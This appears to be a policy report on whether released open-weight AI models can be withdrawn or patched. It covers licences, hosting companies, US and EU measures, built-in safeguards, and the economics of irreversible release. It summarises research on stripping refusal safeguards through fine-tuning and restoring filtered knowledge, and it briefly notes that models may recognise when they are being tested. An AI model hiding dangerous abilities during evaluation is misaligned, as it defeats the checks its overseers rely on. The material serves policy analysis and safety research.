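The available figures measure updating only indirectly. Of the 25 most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 13 dated from 2022 and none from 2026, according to The AI Wire. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, published in 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025. These figures suggest that people keep using old models long after newer ones appear.

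That is weak evidence about patches, because an old model isn't necessarily a faulty one. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing the meanings of texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, presumably because it still does its job well and takes little compute. Measuring the uptake of patches directly would require following the holders of a faulty version and counting how many switched to its replacement. Hugging Face can count requests for each set of files but can't see which version people run on their own machines.

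## What licences, hosting companies and states can still do after release

A developer or government that regrets a release cannot reach every copy of the model, but it can still put pressure on some of the people who use it. The developer may be able to end a holder's legal permission to use the model. A cloud company can stop running the model for its customers. A government can penalise companies that offer the model, or ban its own offices from using it.

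### Licences

A licence gives its holder permission to copy, run and alter a model, and under an ordinary open-source licence the developer cannot withdraw that permission. In April 2024 Microsoft published a model called WizardLM 2 under the widely used Apache licence, then quickly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) notes that people had already downloaded and reshared the model, and that Microsoft could not retract the licence. Those people could lawfully keep using and sharing the model.

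Permissive licences cover 61.4% of the top 500 models, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Another 17.8% have custom licences that restrict what people may do with the model. Some custom licences also let the developer withdraw permission. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may terminate the licence of a holder who breaches it, but it has to find out about the breach first, and other holders keep their permission.

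Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has no termination clause. It lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, with one exception. A company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use Kimi K3 commercially. Companies that run the model only for internal purposes, or only build it into a particular feature of a product, are exempt. The requirement depends on revenue, not on how dangerous the use is. Moonshot can therefore refuse a deal to a large cloud company, but the licence gives it no right to stop a hospital from running its own copy.

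The licence for BLOOM, a language model from the international research project BigScience (2022), reserves the developers' right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" (clause 7). This right covers only use that violates the licence, so it is not a general right to switch the model off. The developers also reserve the right to update the model electronically, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Clause 2 makes the copyright permission irrevocable, subject to the licence's other terms.

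A licence clause doesn't change the model's files. BigCode, a project related to BigScience, adapted its *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* licence from a BigScience one. In the licence's questions and answers, BigCode acknowledges that its models have no built-in mechanism for restricting them, and that remote restriction is possible only where a host can revoke a user's access key. BigCode also dropped the earlier licence's requirement that users try to use the latest version of the model.

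Gagnon and colleagues want developers to have more power than either licence gives them. They propose "modifiable" versions of common licences, under which a developer could require all licence holders to move to a newer version of a model, add restrictions on its use or revoke the licence, provided it acted in good faith and treated all holders alike. In their example, a developer publishes a model that analyses body movements to prevent accidents at work, then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The developer bans that use and gives holders 30 days to comply. Anyone who has passed the model on must also pass on the notice.

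Such a licence would give the developer a legal right to revoke the model, but not the practical ability to do so. To enforce the right against someone who ignores the notice, the developer has to discover that they have a copy, identify them, prove that they are still using it and win in a court whose orders they will obey. Someone running the model on an offline computer is safe from discovery. A fraudster who already risks prison is unlikely to be deterred by a copyright claim. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, because they are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person.

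Even people who would comply with a restriction may never hear of it. Gagnon and colleagues concede that the licence files alone would be unlikely to achieve revocation for everyone downstream. Tse and colleagues add that limits on use often disappear when people upload derivative models. Someone who downloads a derivative may therefore break the original terms without having seen them.

An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that responsible-AI licences like BLOOM's have not been rigorously tested in court and can create a "false sense of security". The people who wrote these licences argue in the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that the possibility of enforcement deters some misuse, but accept that restrictions on paper might not be enough.

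Revoking a licence would probably work best on established companies. A bank has lawyers who read licences, software that scans its products for licence problems, and customers who may ask what it is using. It might well replace a model within 30 days of a notice. That would be useful if the model had a fault that harmed the bank's customers, but a bank is unlikely to misuse a model deliberately, for example to write ransomware.

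### Hosting companies and clouds

Most people who want to use a very large model will pay someone else to run it. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* cites analysts who expect few users to run Kimi K3 on their own machines because of its size. When the weights came out on 27 July 2026, seven providers already offered the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026).

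At those prices, hardly anyone has a financial reason to buy the hardware. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $450,000. The same money would buy 30 billion tokens of output from a host, ignoring the charge for input. A small company that uses a few million tokens a day would take decades to get through that many.

Companies that host a large model can influence who uses it and how. They have much the same powers over their customers as the developer of a closed model, and they can impose stricter terms than the model's own developer did. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to build competing AI systems, although the licence for Kimi K3 from its developer, Moonshot, contains no such ban. Tse and colleagues regard hosting platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining places to check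 who customers are and to monitor use.

This influence is weaker when a cloud company only rents out machines, because the customer loads the weights and the company may not know which model is running. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 18 H100s cost about $9,000 for a week, which a criminal group or a small firm could afford. A cloud company can still ask who the customer is and notice an unusually large order, but 18 chips is an ordinary order, and inspecting what customers run would seriously intrude on their business.

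Competition between hosts also limits what any one of them can achieve by dropping a model. If six of OpenRouter's seven providers of Kimi K3 had dropped it, users could have moved to the seventh. Hosted access ends only if every host refuses to offer the model, including hosts in countries whose governments see no reason to restrict it.

Hosts have the least influence over small models, which people can run on a laptop. As chips get cheaper and small models become more capable, people will be able to do more without a host. Hosts therefore have the most influence soon after the release of a very large model, so a government that wants to use that influence has a reason to act early.

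### American measures against Chinese models

US officials were looking for ways to act on Chinese open-weight models well before Kimi K3. In 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export to. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. By June 2026, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

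Kimi K3 revived these ideas in July. Officials accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other options officials raised, including emergency powers over commercial transactions and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators.

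All of these measures would have applied to American companies, because the weights were already public. The table compares their likely effects on a large host, which needs a contract with Moonshot, and on a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 for its own use.

| Measure | What it would do | Large American host | American company running its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence for exports to Moonshot | Could complicate or end cooperation with Moonshot | Probably little direct effect |
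| Sanctions | Forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot | Could not sign the contract | Doubtful, since a free download may not count as business |
| Supply-chain rule | Let the Commerce Department block risky transactions with companies from rival states | The department could block the contract | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Liability for hosting | Make hosts guarantee security and pay for breaches | Could continue, at greater risk | No effect if it serves no outside customers |
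| Ban on government use | Keep the model out of public offices | Loses public customers for this model | No effect unless the ban also covers it as a contractor |

The last two columns differ largely because of Moonshot's licence. A host used to be able to download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with the company. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit this, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that the licence's new clause weakens that defence for large hosts. A contract with Moonshot is plainly a transaction, so sanctions can forbid it.

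Moonshot's licence forbids large hosts to sell access to Kimi K3 without a signed agreement with the company. If US sanctions stopped a large host from signing one, it couldn't legally sell access. The US government could therefore remove the model from the biggest American clouds without banning the file. Small hosts and internal users would be unaffected, because the licence doesn't require them to sign anything.

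Just Security proposes a different remedy for stolen intellectual property, which is to file a complaint with the US International Trade Commission. The commission can block imports of infringing products, but probably not downloads, because a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that its power over imported articles covers only physical things, not data sent electronically.

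The July proposals met strong opposition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban. He argued that it would do little about the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He took this position even though he acknowledged that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition.

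By early August the administration had a framework for cooperation with developers before release. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework did not restrict open models after release, and that limits on Chinese models were still under separate negotiation. Nvidia, one of America's largest companies, was evidently not deterred by the threats, and on 20 August it began offering Kimi K3 as a trial service on its own site, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026).

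A Commerce Department rule of 16 November blocks Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the US House Select Committee on the CCP. The rule can make it harder for a Chinese developer to train or serve its next model, but it does not stop an American customer from running Kimi K3 on the same chips.

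Bans on government use have advanced further than other restrictions. In December 2025 Congress passed a defence bill that ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma observed in September 2026 that every restriction Congress had enacted on Chinese models worked through the government's own purchasing, including federal contracts. Sharma added that a broader ban on downloads might not be lawful.

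A government can enforce such a ban because it owns the computers, can search them and can discipline employees who disobey. Within those systems the result may come close to a recall. But the ban doesn't affect private use, and removal can be expensive even when a state knows where to look. Sharma compares removing a model to removing Chinese telecoms equipment from rural American networks, where approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and the work was unfinished after six years. Deleting files is much cheaper than replacing radio masts, but an agency that has built its software around a model still has to rebuild and test that software.

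### The European power to order a recall

The EU's AI Act explicitly provides a power to order the recall of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. Deployers are people and organisations that use a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The article defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market.

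Under the Act, withdrawal stops further supply of an AI system, while recall concerns systems that deployers already have. Neither necessarily ends all use, whereas Anthropic ended all use of Claude Fable 5 by switching it off. Both definitions refer to AI systems, which are products built with one or more models, and the Act does not define either term separately for models.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments it offers binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so in practice the request is an order. The Act exempts some open-source models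 from paperwork, but not from Article 93.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it had proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the recall power or its starting date.

If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall Kimi K3, Moonshot could close its own service to European customers and remove the weights from its download page. It could also ask the hosts it has contracts with to stop serving the model in Europe, and publish a notice asking everyone else to delete their copies. This might be enough to comply, because the AI Act defines a recall by what it aims to achieve. But a company in Berlin could still have the weights on its server, and the order would not bind that company.

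Derivatives would need further action. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Hardly anyone who compresses or further trains a model as large as Kimi K3 will use nearly that much. The Commission therefore could not address most makers of derivatives as providers under Article 93.

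National authorities can fill part of this gap. Article 79 lets them require companies to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, whichever model it contains. They could use this power to remove a dangerous medical app from the European market even if the app's maker had never dealt with Moonshot. The power is of little use against someone who keeps a copy of the model at home and sells nothing, or against a host outside Europe with no European business.

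### Whether these means add up to a partial recall

Licences, hosts and states could together end a large share of a model's use. In a hypothetical case, ten hosts handle 95% of all requests to a very large model, and 2,000 other holders handle the rest. If a government persuades all ten hosts to stop, 95% of the use could end within a day, at least until customers find an alternative. But the other 2,000 holders can still run the model and copy it for others. "Partial recall" is therefore a fair description of the drop in use, but it wrongly suggests that the copies have been withdrawn.

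Reducing a model's use helps when the harm comes from ordinary customers using a faulty product. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, moving most clinics and app makers to another model prevents most of the injuries.

These measures do much less against deliberate attacks, because they put most pressure on people with a business to protect. The best argument that they still matter is that a criminal without much money needs a host or a rented server to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Cloud companies that check their customers could delay such a criminal, perhaps long enough for defenders to fix the software under threat. The delay is worth having, but the criminal could shorten it by renting abroad, using a stolen account or switching to a smaller model. The checks would have almost no effect on a state intelligence service with its own data centre.

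Shutting down lawful hosts can also make misuse harder to detect, because it pushes users towards private machines, where no host can report suspicious requests. Security teams lose a convenient way to get help from the model, though those with enough hardware can run it themselves, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

All these measures also have to stay in force, because anyone who has a copy of the model can offer it again as soon as sanctions end or a new host opens in another country.

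## Whether limits can be built into weights before publication

Developers can correct little after publishing a model's weights, so researchers have looked for limits to build in beforehand. Most of these limits reduce the harm a model can do once nobody controls it. A few proposals would let someone withdraw or patch copies that other people already hold.

### Safeguards that resist removal

Developers usually train a nearly finished model to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so anyone who has the weights can undo the change with a little more training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that people can remove such safeguards quickly and cheaply. According to Casper and colleagues, people have altered thousands of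 open-weight text models specifically to disable these safeguards.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the safeguards harder to remove. In one version, the developer repeatedly tries to remove them during training, each time adjusting the weights so that the next attempt works less well. Another version, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material but not of ordinary text.

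Researchers often measure a defence's durability in steps, each one round of adjusting the weights. Developers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same set of attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The study scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with harmful requests. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that has lost most of its knowledge is little help to a criminal. After the attacks, every model scored above 0.74, including the hardened ones. Smaller trials on models with 32 and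 70 billion weights gave similar results.

One of the hardened models did somewhat better than the original, but even before anyone attacked it, it scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Some defences also worked well against a deliberately weakened attack, so tamper-resistant training might stop a half-hearted attempt. This protection would be of little use, however, because one skilled person can share an altered version with everyone else.

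### Filtering the training data

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then tested the models on expert-written questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

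The filter had two stages. A program checked every document against a list of suspicious terms and passed more than 90% of them without further review. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to discard. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, many of which were harmless.

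The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. Measuring what they knew about biological threats was harder, because the answers to the multiple-choice questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

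The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with defences added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models.

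This is the best durability measured for any open-weight safeguard, but the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much the need for suitable training text would hinder an attacker. A well-funded group could run a much larger attack than the one tested.

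A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer along with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested survived retraining combined with supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model's help. Human experts also make better use of documents than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still help a criminal less than an unfiltered one with the same documents. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

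Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within a science or habits such as toxic language. The results also depend on how developers filter, and an attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect. Cybersecurity may be particularly difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Concern about hacking led to both the US order against Claude Fable 5 and Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3. It is still unclear whether a developer could filter out hacking ability without making the model worse at programming and defence.

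Filtering training data doesn't let anyone correct a published model if the filter missed something. But unlike a patch, it needs no cooperation from the people who hold copies, because every copy and derivative lacks the filtered knowledge until somebody trains it back in. Developers have begun to use it. Of the ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 that Casper and colleagues examined, six had documentation that at least briefly mentioned selecting training data for safety. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, though some developers may have used it without saying so.

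### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second model for them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The company AE Studio developed it in collaboration with Anthropic.

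For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a module, which is a small group of extra weights spread throughout the model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the general weights learn from only part of it. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the module from the version it publishes and keep it in a version it hosts for vetted laboratories. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules to keep or delete.

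The main test used models with 800 million weights. The researchers trained them on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They scored a model's knowledge of each subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.5 means the model predicted text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, with almost no loss elsewhere.

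The scores do not fall to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any text. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one deleted topic, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model.

GRAM did much better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The researchers suspect that once a module has started specialising in virology, it also absorbs most of the virology in unlabelled text. This could matter a great deal, since developers train on trillions of tokens and no filter will label all of them correctly.

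There is much less evidence that the deletion would survive a determined attack. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in the *Deep Ignorance* test. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, but the researchers expect that a larger attempt would partly succeed against either. They also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights. Deletion worked better in the larger models relative to ordinary models of the same size, but the larger models still retained more knowledge of the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

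Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest GRAM model. The researchers have not yet tested how the method works with the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei nevertheless cited the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

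GRAM would let a developer keep control of the part it does not publish. Anthropic, for example, could in principle publish a model without its cybersecurity module and host the complete version. It could still withdraw or correct the hosted version, but not the published one. It would also have to guard the module carefully, because anyone with the published model could presumably put a leaked module back. Each module in the 800-million-weight model had about 49 million weights, which take up roughly 100 megabytes.

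### Tracing altered copies

When a derivative causes harm, investigators may want to know which model it came from. A developer can prepare for this by hiding a watermark in the weights. For example, the developer could train the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt, or add a faint numerical pattern that a statistical test can detect. Even without a watermark, investigators can compare two sets of weights and estimate whether the models were trained independently.

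Both methods have trouble with the ways people commonly alter models. Compression, further training and merging can make some watermarks undetectable, even when nobody is trying to remove them. Comparing weights works poorly for a model merged from several others, and is of little use against distillation because the distilled model has its own weights. According to Casper and colleagues, mapping all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons and have to keep up with potentially thousands of new uploads a day. None of the ten model families they examined came with any mention of tracing.

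The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. Tracing could help a hosting platform find unlabelled derivatives or help a developer enforce a licence. But it gives neither any new power to withdraw or correct a model.

Watermarks may be most useful before publication. A developer that sends weights to a few approved researchers could mark each copy differently and, if one leaked, find out whose it was. Marking copies would not have let Meta withdraw its first LLaMA model after it leaked, but it might have made the recipients more careful.

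### Chips that run only authorised models

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes controlling the chips that run models. Chips are easier to control than files because only a handful of manufacturers make the most advanced chips. Gomes argues that restricting open weights would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign cloud companies and push other users towards services that nobody monitors.

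The proposal draws on FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design that would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's use follows certain rules. The chip could then provide attestation, a verifiable signed statement of what it is running. Gomes suggests three initial rules. Chips would log large training runs, the most capable models would run only as registered copies on attested hardware, and chips would report regularly to an oversight body. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its abilities but would not shut down at once. Machines without an internet connection could use licences that need periodic renewal.

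Such a system could restore the power to correct a model. If the oversight body stopped authorising a model, the files would stay on people's disks but the chips would not run them. The body could also force everyone to install a patch by authorising only the corrected version.

To achieve this, the system has to prevent people from running the model on other chips. The developer could encrypt the published weights and give the key only to approved chips, though the model would then no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated such methods on the largest models. Alternatively, the developer could publish ordinary weights and rely on chips to recognise models they should not run. The chips would also have to recognise derivatives, which raises the same difficulties as tracing, and older chips would not enforce the rules at all.

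Most of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. Many processors already have secure areas that hide code and data from the rest of the computer, but these are mainly general-purpose processors, which run AI slowly. In tests Gomes cites, graphics chips ran DeepSeek models 12 times faster on average. Another system can move a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but its designers measured this with at most 16 kilobytes of data. Even compressed, Kimi K3 is more than 80 million times larger.

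FlexHEG would mainly go into new chips, and its early versions may have to trade security against the complexity of the rules they can enforce. Gomes accepts that existing chips would remain in use for years, but compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which also took years and was still worthwhile. The comparison is fair for reducing total use but less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal needs only a few old or smuggled chips. Small models that run on a laptop would also escape control unless the rules covered ordinary computers.

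Regular reports would take away some of the privacy users get from running a model on their own machines, even if cryptography allowed a chip to prove that it had followed the rules without revealing the user's data. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use the same controls to watch or stop computing they dislike, and that even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that someone else can switch off remotely.

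To prevent such abuse, Gomes wants several parties to approve any restriction, as with the codes that unlock nuclear weapons. Gomes also wants public records of every action, rules that expire unless renewed, and seats for civil society groups on the oversight body. These protections are necessary because whoever controlled the authorisations could do to privately held copies what the US Commerce Department did to Claude Fable 5. But requiring several parties to agree would delay an urgent withdrawal, such as the one in June, for which American officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

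## How irreversibility changes the decision to publish

Filtering the training data and building in other limits can make a mistaken release less harmful, but they can't make it reversible. Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s and found that, when more information is expected, waiting can be better even if acting now would do more good than harm on average.

### The value of being able to wait

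Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The loss of the old forests would be permanent, while waiting would leave planners free to build the road later. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion independently. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until more is known.

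*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a business example. A factory costs $800 to build and then makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386 today, because the owner avoids being left with a factory that loses money.

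Waiting is worth the extra $86 only because the owner will learn the new price and can still build afterwards. Someone who had to choose between building today and never building should build today. If the factory cost less than $642, the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this reasoning into a general theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that their theory and the earlier work on the environment are mathematically equivalent. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) treats the case for delay as well established for all-or-nothing choices. Economists disagree about how widely it holds for choices that can be made by degrees, such as how much of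 a forest to cut down. A developer either publishes a particular set of weights or doesn't, so the all-or-nothing case applies.

Irreversible steps can still be worth taking. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step, and that the decision maker should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

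### A release over two periods

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer believes its new model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the model is safe, publishing it brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, publishing it brings a benefit of 10 in the first period and a loss of 150 in the second, once people have learned to misuse it.

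Publishing now brings 10 in the first period whether or not the model is safe. In the second period there is a 0.9 chance of gaining 10, which adds 9 to the expected value, and a 0.1 chance of losing 150, which subtracts 15. The expected value is therefore 10 + 9 − 15 = 4. A developer that only asks whether the expected value is positive would publish.

If the developer waits instead, it gives up the first period's value of 10. But if it learns during that period whether the model is safe, it can publish only if it is, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it hosts the model in the first period and withdraws it if it turns out to be dangerous, the expected value is 10 + 9 = 19, provided that hosting brings the same benefits as publishing.

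| Decision | First period | Second period, if safe | Second period, if dangerous | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −150 | 4 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Host, then withdraw if dangerous | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because a developer that has learned nothing would not publish in the second period. The harmless first period would be over, and publishing would have an expected result of 9 − 15 = −6. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, publishing now is better, with an expected result of 4 rather than 0.

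Arrow and Fisher's option value is how much more waiting is worth with learning than without it, which here is 9. Fisher and Hanemann compare it to a tax on the irreversible step. With a tax of 9, publishing now would be worth −5, and even a developer that ignored the prospect of learning would wait.

Waiting forgoes 10 in benefits and avoids an expected loss of 150 times the probability of danger, so it is the better choice if that probability is above 1 in 15, or 6.7%. Publishing now has a positive expected value if the probability is below 12.5%. Between 6.7% and 12.5%, publishing now is better than never publishing, but worse than waiting.

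Hosting rarely brings all the benefits of publishing. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside server gets nothing from a hosted model. If hosting brought only half the benefits in the first period and the developer then published the model if it was safe, the total would be 5 + 9 = 14. Even if hosting brought no benefits, the total would be 9, the same as for waiting.

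The bigger weakness is the assumption that the host will find the danger and act on it. If it does so only with probability w, hosting a model for both periods is worth 4 + 15w. That is 19 if the host always finds the danger and withdraws the model, and 4, the same as publishing, if it never does. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, similarly compares committing at once, waiting and running a pilot. A pilot lets a company learn while leaving the main decision open. But the paper notes, citing earlier research, that a series of decisions has option value only if there is a real decision to make later. Hosting therefore has less option value than it appears to if the host would hesitate to withdraw a popular model.

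### How much a developer can learn first

In the example, one period is enough to find out for certain whether the model is dangerous, but real tests miss some dangerous models. Suppose the developer waits and runs tests that never raise a false alarm but catch a dangerous model only half the time. Waiting is then worth 1.5, less than publishing now. Waiting is the better choice only if the tests catch more than two thirds of dangerous models.

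Nobody knows whether current tests are good enough to justify a release that can't be undone. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

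Hosting a model can reveal problems that tests miss, because many people use it in ways its developer did not think of. It reveals less about what people would do with the weights. The developer can investigate that by attacking its own model before publishing it, for instance by training away its refusals and testing the modified model.

A developer can also learn from other companies' hosted models. If closed models usually reach a given level of ability first, researchers can study them at that level while their developers can still withdraw them. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommends using closed models as leading indicators because open models are likely to show similar abilities within months or years.

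*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared the hacking abilities of two open-weight models with those of closed models released earlier. On 70 tasks that each tested a particular skill, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

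AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer of these tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to maximize their performance. The tests did not measure other abilities, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months, based on outside data. Newer open models may be closer, at least in software engineering, where Kimi K3 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 only weeks after Fable 5 came out.

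A lag of four to seven months is long enough to run many tests and to repair the most serious security flaws a closed model finds, but probably too short for every hospital and water company to install the repairs. AISI describes the lag as a short preparation time. The leading models also keep improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks they could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.8 during the lag, so researchers studying what open models will soon be able to do also have to deal with considerably stronger closed models.

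Research on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 can show what an attacker could do with a model that capable, and GLM-5.2 turned out to be about that capable. But the developers trained the two models differently, so GLM-5.2 may have faults that Opus 4.6 lacks, and finding those requires studying GLM-5.2 itself.

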